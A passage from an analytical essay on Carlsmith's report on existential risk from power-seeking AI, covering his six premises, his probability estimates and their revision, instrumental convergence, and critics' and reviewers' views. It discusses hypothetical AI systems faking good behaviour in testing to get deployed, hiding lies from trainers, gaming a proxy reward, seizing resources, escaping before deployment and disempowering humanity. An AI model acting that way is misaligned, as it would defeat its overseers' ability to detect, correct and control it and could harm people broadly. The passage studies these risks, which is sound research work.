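Carlsmith attributed most of the remaining 20% to the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are not very useful together. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need them. He thought forecasters had a poor record with arguments of the form "people use ability Y for this task, so machines will need it too". The self-driving cars of 2021, for instance, had little of the broad understanding of their situation that one might have expected them to need.

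Companies might also automate work with many specialized systems. In one of his examples, several systems together do a chief executive's long-term planning: one proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides them into tasks. None of these systems is trying to run the company, but the group as a whole plans, so it still counts under his definition. Specialization makes premise 2 false only if the combined system doesn't plan.

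If Carlsmith had been certain of premise 2 and kept his other estimates the same, his total would have been 0.051 / 0.80, or about 6.4%. His explicit doubt about whether people will have reason to build AI systems that plan lowers his total by about 1.3 percentage points.

### Building systems that won't seek power

Premise 3 depends on what counts as seeking power in unintended ways. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when designers didn't intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that misjudges a share price has made a mistake, but its behaviour isn't misaligned if it was trying to make money as its designers wanted. Not all misaligned behaviour is dangerous to humanity. An electrical grid system with a faulty objective might, in certain storms, send electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. People could be badly hurt, but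 the system isn't trying to get more computing power or to stop engineers from taking back control.

A system is fully PS-aligned (PS means power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe. It is practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on any input it will in fact receive. Whether a system meets the practical standard therefore depends partly on what people allow it to encounter. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor who wants money for himself. The employer pays him, keeps him away from the company bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. The contractor then has to be honest only in the situations he actually meets. If he became very good at hacking, the same precautions might fail.

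Two problems make it hard to give a system the right objectives. One is that developers usually train on a proxy, a measure that correlates with what they want but isn't identical to it. When researchers rewarded a system in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. The other is that a system may learn the wrong objective even when the measure of success is exactly right. If every training maze has a green arrow beside the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and in a new maze it will go to the arrow even if the exit is somewhere else. Much of machine learning searches for systems that score well and gives developers little direct control over the objectives those systems end up with.

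For these reasons, Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but he gives premise 3 a probability of only 40% because practical PS-alignment might be much easier. Developers could give systems short-term objectives, limit them to narrow skills, or monitor them closely. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might also help a lot.

The premise also requires that PS-aligned systems be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. A system that openly misbehaves in testing won't look attractive. A misaligned system could pass the tests by pretending, but only if it cared about being deployed and escaped detection. He wasn't sure how common this would be, especially since developers would be watching for it.

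An extremely useful system would still be tempting to use. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan military campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power if they had the chance. In a pandemic or a close election, some people would want their help despite the danger. Competition would then push more careful people to use the chimpanzees too.

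### From damage to catastrophe

Carlsmith puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $160 billion in 2021 dollars, and the damage in premise 4 is about six times that. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He gives premise 4 a probability of 65%, largely because, if the earlier premises are true, people are probably building systems that would seek power once deployed, and they have strong reasons to deploy them.

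Most of the remaining 35% reflects the hope that people will get warnings from weaker systems and respond to them in time. Developers, regulators and insurers would have reasons to avoid losses on this scale. But a warning may not lead to a solution. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn only to avoid lies they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts to seek power would fail, so visible incidents might become rarer even though nobody had fixed the cause. And some developers might continue despite the warnings. Carlsmith points to climate change, where scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s and emissions kept rising.

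Carlsmith gives premise 5 a credence of 40%. A system that seeks power may not get it. Its hacking would have to beat the defences of its time, it would need money and hardware to acquire more computing power, and other AI systems might help people contain it. Governments and companies have also held back from some technologies that they had strong reasons to pursue, such as human cloning and, in some countries, nuclear power. But the estimate assumes that misaligned systems have already done over $1 trillion of damage, and Carlsmith thinks things would then be "looking dire". People could also lose control to many systems that compete with one another, just as chimpanzees have little say in the world even though no single person rules it.

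Carlsmith gives premise 6 a probability of 95%, though he says he hadn't thought about it very much. Someone could reject it if they expected AI systems to use the future well, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to value the same good things. He doubts that systems would adopt a goal just because it is right. A program made to try to lose at chess won't start trying to win if developers make it more intelligent, even if it learns what people mean by "good".

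### Why expect a planner to seek power

Writers before Carlsmith often argued that a utility maximizer would seek power because power helps with almost any final goal. Carlsmith needs a similar conclusion for systems that merely plan, and he gets it from a hypothesis he calls instrumental convergence. The hypothesis covers APS systems that aren't fully aligned and whose misaligned behaviour includes strategically aware planning "in pursuit of problematic objectives". Carlsmith says people should expect "in general and by default" that such a system won't be fully PS-aligned either, meaning that it will seek power in unintended ways on some physically possible inputs.

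The hypothesis supports a prediction about any particular situation, which he sets out in three conditions:

- the system would be planning there for a problematic objective;
- seeking power there would help it achieve that objective;
- the models it uses for planning put it in a position to recognize this.

If all three hold, power-seeking is what to expect by default, whether or not the system maximizes anything.

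The main reason for this prediction is that power helps agents achieve their objectives, which Carlsmith says is true almost by definition. He uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. He suggests thinking of it as having more options, since an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one. Following Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, an earlier writer on AI drives, he lists more specific things that would usually help, including staying in existence, keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* suggests that most if not all goals on such lists can be treated as forms of power-seeking.

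Carlsmith gives one experimental example, in which OpenAI researchers trained two teams of AI players in simulated hide and seek. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps, yet both learned to take control of them. The hiders used blocks to shut the seekers out. When the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. This fits the idea that systems learn to control whatever affects their success. But the environment was very simple, the researchers weren't trying to prevent resource-seeking, and it isn't clear how much the players planned. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems that plan with broad models of the real world.

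Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that alignment will be difficult. He notes that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for many goals and in many situations, to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. A person could accept that money would help with most projects and still doubt that most people will devote themselves to getting it. Carlsmith's three conditions are meant to bridge this gap by requiring a system that plans and can recognize what power would do for its objective. The gap remains if a system recognizes that power would help but still doesn't pursue it.

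Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's basic desires were chosen at random. It finds biases towards some kinds of choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires. This last bias supports one item on Bostrom's list. But a bias can be small, so it doesn't by itself justify expecting a given system to seek power by default.

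### Objections and replies

Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about many systems, so there could be exceptions. He imagines a version of the grid system that plans carefully to send electricity only to one town but never considers plans that involve gaining power. Training might produce systems like this, since developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they see. He thinks it would be excellent news if such systems were easy to build. But the system would have to use a detailed model of the world to pursue its objective while consistently ignoring one kind of plan that would help, which he says "feels like a delicate dance".

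Garfinkel suggested a human analogy to Carlsmith. People rarely consider plans that involve murder, perhaps because their upbringing has taught them not to. Carlsmith answers that murder usually doesn't serve people's objectives anyway, because most people care about not killing others and killers face many other obstacles and penalties. He expects people to consider murder much more often when it often would serve their aims, as for a sociopath in a violent and lawless place. The analogy therefore gives only limited support to the idea that training can remove useful options from a planner's thinking.

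A system might also consider plans to gain power and reject them because they score badly on its objectives. The grid system's objectives, for example, could favour one town and still count against unauthorized control of computers. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of building such a system is closely related to the difficulty of giving a system good objectives in general.

Critics also point out that people plan all the time and mostly don't seem hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on their circumstances. Few people spend their lives trying to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People also have roughly the same abilities as those around them and are constrained by laws, physical limits and their own moral views. A system with greater abilities and fewer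 constraints might gain power much more easily. The reply makes it easier to believe that planners will seek power when it is easy to get, but it also shows that planning alone doesn't determine what a system does.

Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, have argued that people seek power because evolution favoured those who did, and that AI systems won't share this history. Carlsmith thinks simple versions of this objection miss his argument, which is that power would help AI systems achieve their objectives, not that they will resemble people. He takes more seriously a stronger version, that developers might find power-seeking fairly easy to remove if they train against it, whereas evolution never selected against it. This version bears on how difficult practical PS-alignment is, and therefore on premise 3.

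He also considers dropping the concept of planning altogether. Suppose a system brings about some kind of outcome across a wide range of complicated situations. If its behaviour should carry over to a new situation where seeking power would produce more of that outcome, one might expect it to seek power there. This version of the argument does not use the concepts of models or objectives, but it depends heavily on whether the behaviour would carry over. If developers trained the system to get results without visible power-seeking, there is less reason to think it would start seeking power in a new situation.

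Carlsmith suspects that the ability to produce an outcome in many situations might require something like planning. In 2021 he was open to arguing from that ability, but he still preferred the argument from planning.

### The missing credence

Carlsmith gives no separate probability to instrumental convergence, which links planning to power-seeking. Doubts about it mostly affect premise 3. If planners with bad objectives seldom sought power, PS-aligned systems would be easier to build, and a forecaster should give premise 3 a lower probability than Carlsmith's 40%. But Carlsmith also had other reasons to doubt the premise, such as the possibility that monitoring works well, and he doesn't say how much each reason contributes to the 60% probability that the premise is false.

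Two invented forecasters show why the 40% can't be taken apart afterwards. Each thinks premise 3 would have a probability of only 10% if instrumental convergence were false. One is 90% confident that it is true, and gives premise 3 about 43% in that case. The other is only 50% confident, but gives 70%:

0.9 × 0.433 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.40

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

If the two forecasters agree with Carlsmith about everything else, both will report 5.1%. If they then become certain that instrumental convergence is true and change nothing else, the confident forecaster's total rises to about 5.6% and the other's to about 9.0%. Doubts about the link between planning and power had therefore lowered the first estimate by less than half a percentage point and the second by nearly four points. Carlsmith's calculation doesn't show how much assuming only that systems plan would lower his estimate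 either, because his 40% could stand for either pattern or for many others.

Carlsmith may already have counted some of this doubt in premise 2. He tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that predictions like the one above would hold for any system that has them. If a system ignores obvious chances to gain useful power, one could say either that instrumental convergence has failed for that system or that it wasn't planning in the intended sense. The second answer is a doubt about whether people will build such planners, and Carlsmith mentions neural networks that don't plan "in the predictively relevant sense" when he explains his 20% doubt about premise 2.

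He warns that people may mix up weaker and stronger concepts of planning during the argument, and he thanks Shah for pressing objections of this kind. Premise 2 is easiest to believe if the concept is weak, since companies will surely want systems that can schedule deliveries or organize a research project. The step to power-seeking needs a stronger concept, in which the planning carries over to an unfamiliar situation and the system notices that power would help and acts on it. A reader might assign premise 2 a probability of 80% with delivery schedules in mind, then judge premise 3 as if those same systems planned in the stronger way. Multiplying the two numbers would give too high a result, because the second wouldn't be conditional on the kind of planning the first assumed. Readers can avoid this by choosing one meaning at the start and keeping to it.

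Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, divides the argument differently. She makes goal-directedness a separate claim, alongside claims about timelines and capability, and treats misaligned goals and power-seeking separately. A forecaster using this version could assign one probability to whether systems pursue goals and another to whether they would seek power. However, her definition requires systems to pursue goals consistently over long periods, which Carlsmith's does not. Fewer systems therefore meet her condition than his, so a forecaster couldn't simply use the same probability in both arguments.

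For that review, Hadshar interviewed only six researchers, all working on existential risk from AI, and no sceptics. One was less certain about goal-directedness and power-seeking than about other parts of the argument, because too little was known about how goal-directed systems would become. Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but limited empirical evidence, and as of October 2023 she knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system. A forecaster estimating the probability of instrumental convergence at that time would therefore have had to rely mostly on arguments.

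### How firm the 5% was

Carlsmith tested the calculation by entering low and high values for the premises, and the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Because the calculation multiplies six probabilities, modest changes to each can change the total a lot. If every premise had the same probability, 46% each would give a total of about 1%, and 86% each would give about 40%. Drawing values at random from ranges for each premise produced a narrower spread, but that method missed some possible correlations between the premises. For example, a person who is too optimistic about alignment may also be too optimistic about containing the damage.

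His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He also had two doubts that weren't about any single premise. The argument describes a fairly specific future, and he suspected that such visions usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed these questions with were also already worried about AI, so he might have absorbed their views without good reason. He tried to allow for both doubts in his credences but said this was hard.

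The six premises also leave out some ways AI systems could seize power. An AI system might escape before anyone decided to deploy it, or a scientist might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Systems that don't meet the APS definition might seek power too. The 5.1% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, if the credences are right. Carlsmith would have added "a percentage point or two" for these cases, bringing it to about 6% or 7%, though he called this adjustment especially unprincipled. The adjusted figure still leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power, or in which misaligned systems do damage without seeking power.

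An appendix reduces the argument to three premises. The first is that APS systems become possible and affordable (65%). The second is that practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (35%). The third is that the misaligned systems people deploy disempower humanity badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.0455, which Carlsmith again rounds to 5%. In the forum thread *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*, he told a critic that the shorter version was a first step toward avoiding the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of getting too low a figure by multiplying many conditional probabilities. He also thought that leaving a claim undivided could hide how many things must happen for it to be true.

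The shorter argument should give at least 5.1%, because every scenario that satisfies the six premises also satisfies its three, but it gives slightly less. The gap is tiny beside a range of 1% to 40%, and both figures round to 5%. The appendix also states both versions in terms of things going well. In the shorter one, there is a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems, a 65% chance that alignment isn't much harder if they can, and an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe if alignment is much harder. This gives 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 0.95. Carlsmith didn't think these exercises did much to remove bias, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

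The shorter, three-premise version makes doubts about planning even harder to find. It has no separate premise about incentives, so the 35% for alignment difficulty covers both cases where people have strong incentives to build planners and cases where they don't. Carlsmith says he lowered it from 40% because, without such incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. If the two versions are consistent, his figure for alignment difficulty without strong incentives must be 15%, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. The appendix doesn't state that 15%, and a reader couldn't calculate it from the three-premise version alone.

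## How the report's estimate rose from 5% to above 10%

In May 2022, thirteen months after releasing the report, Carlsmith added notes to it saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not change the six premises, so a stronger premise about AI goals can't explain the increase.

In one of the brief notes, at the start of the chapter on probabilities, Carlsmith writes that his "probability estimates" have shifted, but he gives only the new total. He doesn't appear to have published revised credences for the separate premises since then. "Above 10%" is also only a lower limit, so his credence could be 11% or 30%.

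The old and new figures may not cover the same event. The 5% excluded scenarios outside the six premises, for which Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two. The note describes the new figure as his "overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070". If that includes the other scenarios, the new figure should be compared with 6% or 7%, and the estimate may have grown by only about half. But when Carlsmith wrote about the change in 2023, he compared the new figure with the 5% and said he had more than doubled his estimate.

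### What it takes to pass 10%

Before rounding, the 2021 credences multiply to 5.14%, so the product has to grow by a factor of about 1.95 to reach 10%. Only premise 3 (alignment is much harder) or premise 5 (the power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone) could do this alone, and either would have to rise from 40% to about 78%. Certainty about premise 1 or premise 4 alone would bring the total to 7.9%, and certainty about premise 2 or premise 6 would add less.

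The table shows some combinations of changes. Only the first row contains Carlsmith's own credences; the others are illustrations.

| Change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (April 2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Certainty about the first two premises | 100% | 100% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 9.9% |
| Higher credence in the first three | 90% | 95% | 50% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 10.6% |
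| Slightly higher credence in the first five | 74% | 91% | 46% | 74% | 46% | 95% | 10.0% |
| Higher credence in premises 3 to 5 only | 65% | 80% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 95% | 10.2% |

Someone could be certain that APS systems will be affordable by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them, agree with Carlsmith about everything else, and still arrive at an estimate just under 10%. Adding the percentage point or two he allows for other scenarios would bring the total above 10%. So greater confidence that people will build such systems can explain the rise, but only if it is close to certainty.

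In the row with slightly higher credence in five premises, no credence rises by more than 11 percentage points, so Carlsmith could have doubled his total without changing his mind much about any single premise.

### Carlsmith's explanation

Carlsmith gave his most direct account of the change in a 2023 essay about how people should expect their views on AI risk to develop. He wrote that he had realized "fairly quickly" after releasing the report that 5% was too low. He had put 65% on the relevant systems arriving by 2070, so an overall estimate of 5% implied a risk of about 8% if they did arrive. He was therefore predicting that, if he saw perhaps billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened.

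If his 65% for premise 1 stayed the same, a total above 10% requires a risk of more than 15% once APS systems are feasible (0.10 / 0.65 ≈ 0.154). That would mean he had underestimated the later premises, as in the last row of the table, though he doesn't say which ones.

The 8% slightly understates the danger his original numbers implied. In the essay, Carlsmith describes the 65% as his credence that developers will build such systems, but premise 1 covers only whether building them becomes possible and affordable. If people also have strong incentives to build them, his 2021 credences imply a risk of 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 9.9%. His doubt about incentives therefore explains some of the gap between the 8% and the fear he expected to feel.

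He attributes the mistake to relying too much on his gut. For years he had found the arguments for AI risk fairly convincing without feeling worried, and he took this as a sign that something might be wrong with the arguments. By 2023 he gave his lack of fear less weight, partly because he had noticed his gut reacting to things he already expected.

One example was a paper in which researchers put 25 AI agents in a simulated town resembling the computer game *The Sims*, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith had been thinking about whether people live in a simulation, and the paper made this feel more likely to him. Yet a year earlier he would have been very confident that he would one day see something like it, and a friend had told him to expect it. He concluded that he already had the information but his gut feeling had not reflected it.

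Carlsmith shows how the same failure could distort an estimate of AI risk. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in catastrophe should be:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

Before the scary model exists, though, it may feel unreal to them, so they may use 20% where they should have used 50%. They then report 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 18%. When the model arrives and is as clever as they expected, their estimate jumps to 50%, even though nothing has surprised them.

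This inconsistency could cost them money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. While the model is still far off, they might agree to sell the ticket for $30 if the model turns out scary smart. They expect to value the ticket at $20 then, so the deal looks good. But once they see that the model is scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 and still have to sell it for $30. Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting on a bet about the end of the world.

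Fear isn't always more accurate when the danger is close. A person with a phobia of flying may know that a crash will seem much more likely once they board, but that is no reason to raise their estimate today. Carlsmith accepts that deciding whether to trust one's present or future self is a judgement call. He usually trusts his future self on AI because that self will have seen much more of it, and he thinks he should also defer to that self if it turns out to be less worried.

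This explanation gives other people only a limited reason to adopt his higher estimate. In 2022 he was predicting how he would react to systems that didn't yet exist, and a reader who expects to react more calmly could keep the original 5%. The rise above 10% wasn't a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, six months after the note.

### How surprising a doubling should be

The same essay discusses a limit on how far people should expect their own credences to rise. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by likelihood. If someone at 5% thought there was a 60% chance of later being at 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.6 × 0.10 = 6% to the average, which is more than 5%. In general, nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their credence ever growing by a factor of x, so the limit is 50% for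 a doubling and 10% for a tenfold increase.

Carlsmith noted that, by this rule, he should have given a probability below 50% in 2021 to later more than doubling his estimate, yet he soon did more than double it. He wrote that the evidence he had received in between may have been worrying enough to justify the increase, but that he may simply have been wrong before. In that case, he wrote, it was better to say "oops" than to defend an old number for the sake of consistency.

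The rule alone doesn't show that the 5% was a mistake, because an event with a probability just under 50% is hardly surprising. Moving from 5% to 10% takes the odds from 1 to 19 up to 1 to 9, which requires evidence only about 2.1 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Thirteen months of AI research could plausibly supply evidence that strong. The main evidence for a mistake is Carlsmith's own report that he changed his mind by rethinking the same question.

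Carlsmith's estimate had also moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. Someone at 1% should be at least 90% confident that they will never reach 10%, so they can't consistently expect a change of mood to take them there. Carlsmith mentions Katja Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once and report a number based on whichever part is prominent. If so, part of the difference between two published figures may come from what the forecaster was thinking about on each occasion.

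Carlsmith argues that a rational person can predict the direction in which their credence will move, though people often suppose otherwise. He illustrates this with another of Grace's examples. A passenger on a boat travelling down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after the first mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is now 8%, and it will rise to 10% if she sees no sign. She is therefore 80% sure that she will become more worried, though she also thinks she will probably survive.

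Someone who accepted Carlsmith's 2021 credences and then learned only that APS systems had become affordable should have raised their estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. Learning that people also had strong incentives to build them would have raised it to 9.9%, nearly double the original figure, without any new pessimism about alignment. Under those credences, these first two premises had a 52% chance of both coming true (0.65 × 0.80). Evidence had settled neither premise by May 2022, so Carlsmith's own revision went beyond this predictable rise.

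### Evidence that people are building planners

Forecasts soon gave some support to the first premise. Metaculus's probability that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 rose from 54% when Carlsmith cited it to above 90% by September 2023. Over roughly the same period, the site's median date for a weaker kind of general AI moved from 2038 to 2027. Raising premise 1 to 90% accordingly would bring Carlsmith's 2021 total to 7.1%. However, these forecasts concern capability, and a system could match people on the tests used in the forecasts without making plans of its own.

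There were also early signs that people would build planners once they could. In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith mentions Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps, and Chaos-GPT, a version given destructive goals. Neither had the advanced capability or accurate understanding of power that an APS system needs, but they suggest that some people will turn a model into an agent out of curiosity or for show, even without the strong incentives that premise 2 describes.

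By 2025, several people on the forum LessWrong thought Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2 was too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the figure in the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a post about the benefits of seeking modest safety improvements from AI companies. He called the 5% an example of the multiple-stage fallacy and complained that it involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

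Another commenter replied that this misdescribed premise 2, which requires strong incentives to build APS systems, not just someone attempting it. APS systems are also a much narrower class than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still thought 80% was too low and put the premise at about 90%, or perhaps 95% depending on the exact wording. They also agreed that the report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, because AI systems could easily take over even if nobody had strong incentives to build APS systems.

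A third participant thought even 90% was much too low and offered to bet against it. They suggested testing whether people would spend more than $1 billion a year trying to build such systems. They found it hard to think of a definition of "strong incentives" that hadn't already been met, since people were "clearly trying to do this right now".

The commenter at 90% had a much larger sum than $1 billion in mind, and agreed that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system. The remaining doubt was about what other AI might exist by the time anyone could build one. Some other kind of AI might work better, one that doesn't, for example, plan using an accurate model of what it would gain from power. Other systems might even automate the whole economy before there were strong incentives to build APS systems. The commenter wanted to exclude that case because it would differ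 so much from the one Carlsmith described.

Much of this disagreement is about wording. Carlsmith didn't name a level of spending that would count as a strong incentive. The participants gave no figures for what companies were spending on agents, so the exchange is better evidence of how obvious the premise had come to seem than of how much companies were spending. Their arguments do show that heavy spending on agents that carry out long tasks would strongly support the claim that people want AI systems to plan, but would be weaker evidence that they want systems with strategic awareness, which Carlsmith's definition also requires.

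Raising Carlsmith's credence in premise 2 from 80% to 90% or 95%, with his other credences unchanged, would raise his total only to 5.8% or 6.1%. Yudkowsky objected more to Carlsmith's way of thinking. He suggested that a 5% risk had appealed to people because it sounded moderate, and one defender took him to be treating the 80% as a symptom of bad reasoning. Someone else objected that an error can be obvious only in hindsight. Carlsmith's account of his gut gives Yudkowsky some support, since Carlsmith also attributes the low estimate to something other than the evidence. But Carlsmith thinks he erred in how he imagined living alongside APS systems, whereas Yudkowsky had singled out a premise about whether people would build them.

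### The shortened version

In March 2023, Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* announced an edited version less than half as long as the original. He wrote the shortened version for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The argument seems to have changed little. Thorstad, who bases his statement of it on the shortened version, keeps the 2070 deadline and notes that Carlsmith still makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones.

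The conclusion describes the steps in words. Carlsmith thinks it "more likely than not" that building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable within his lifetime, and he expects strong incentives to build them. He finds it "quite plausible" that keeping them from seeking power will be difficult. He also finds it plausible that people will deploy them anyway, with catastrophic effects, and that efforts to correct the problem will fail. These phrases are compatible with his 2021 credences and with considerably higher ones. If he had kept 65% and 80% for the first two premises, his credences in the next three would have to average about 58% to give a 10% chance of disempowerment. In 2021 they averaged about 47%. (Both are geometric means, the appropriate average for numbers that are multiplied together.)

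Carlsmith then gives a total probability of "greater than 10%" that he will live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity against its will. This is his most recent published figure in this line of work. Unlike the May 2022 figure, it covers disempowerment whether or not that turns out to be an existential catastrophe, and it runs to the end of his life instead of to 2070. The first difference matters little, because at his 95% for premise 6, a 10% chance of disempowerment would mean a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. The second could matter more if he lives well past 2070. The book came out in 2025, but he had already quoted the figure in the March 2023 announcement, so it wasn't a response to the AI agents that companies have released since.

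## What reviewers estimated from the same six premises

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to read drafts of Carlsmith's report and give their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, with a summary of the numbers and main objections, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to above 77%.

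| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2, a computer scientist | >99% | 50% | None given | >80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
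| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous 1, a software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
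| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | Not separated | 95% | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together | | | >77% |

Almost all the reviewers worked from the same definitions and the same six premises, so the spread in their estimates can't come from some answering a question about maximizers and others a question about planners. Nate Soares of MIRI is a partial exception, because he used the three-premise version and had in mind a broader class of dangerous AI than Carlsmith's APS systems. Anonymous 2 may also have misread premise 6.

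Premise 2, that people will have strong incentives to build planners, accounts for little of the reviewers' disagreement. Apart from Thorstad's 20%, every estimate for it is between 50% and 90%. Estimates for premise 1 range from 10% to above 99%, and those for premise 3 from 0.1% to 95%.

The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers, and some may have stayed close to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, but his total of 0.5% was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems to arrive later, and he thought people could correct failures fairly easily unless AI abilities jumped suddenly or many systems kept up a deception for a long time. He also thought the systems that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from ours. His lower estimate therefore didn't depend on disputing anything Carlsmith said about planning.

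### Garfinkel on planning and objectives

Garfinkel had already lowered his estimate after losing confidence in the classic arguments. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called premise 3 the most important point of disagreement and found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report.

He asked why planning should matter. By his definition, a system plans when it improves how it acts by running an internal simulation instead of trying things out in the world. Given enough experience, learning could then produce any behaviour that planning can. A chess program, for example, will learn to protect its queen if it plays enough games. So knowing that a system plans isn't enough to predict how it will behave.

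He did see one way planning could raise the risk. A Bond villain who had to learn world conquest by trial and error would give himself away long before he succeeded, but one who could rehearse in his head might not. Likewise, developers watching a system learn this way would notice and penalize clumsy attempts to seize power, but they might miss the same attempts inside a simulation they couldn't read. On this account, the danger comes from planning that people can't inspect, which Carlsmith's definition doesn't distinguish from planning they can.

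Carlsmith replied that his definition covers any system that chooses actions by modelling their effects, whether or not its general way of acting changes. In the comments on the published reviews, Garfinkel compared versions of AlphaGo with and without the procedure that searches ahead through possible games. The version with search makes better moves when it has more time, while the version without it plays whatever its training has settled, which he doubted was planning in any useful sense. Carlsmith thought a fixed network could in principle run something like simulations before answering. He accepted that systems that plan in Garfinkel's stricter sense are more likely to behave unexpectedly, since they can improve without new data. But he thought the looser sense was enough for his argument, because a system whose simulations became good enough could discover that power would help and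 act on that immediately.

Garfinkel also distrusted talk of an AI system's "objectives". His example was a couch potato, who plans (he considers going to the gym and decides to stay in) and knows what power is, but doesn't try to get much of it. Treating the design of such a system as a matter of choosing the right objectives makes it seem like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and aiming them so exactly that it stays still. Garfinkel saw no sign that a real couch potato's habits depend on such a delicate balance. Carlsmith repeated his point that people do seek power when it is easy enough to get. He said the important question is whether developers can build a couch potato that also far outperforms humans at science, strategy and hacking, though he admitted that some very good scientists are rather like couch potatoes.

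Garfinkel accepted the traditional instrumental convergence claim that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best strategy includes harmful grabs for power, but he doubted Carlsmith's claim about the systems people will actually train. In his example, trainers penalize a system for anything close to violence and for walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT", but the training environment contains only one such door. In a new building, the system might walk through other fire exits and still refuse to hurt anyone, so it would be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith called the example useful and said his own treatment of objectives needed more clarity here, since "put too little weight on fire exits" isn't obviously the sort of objective that power would serve.

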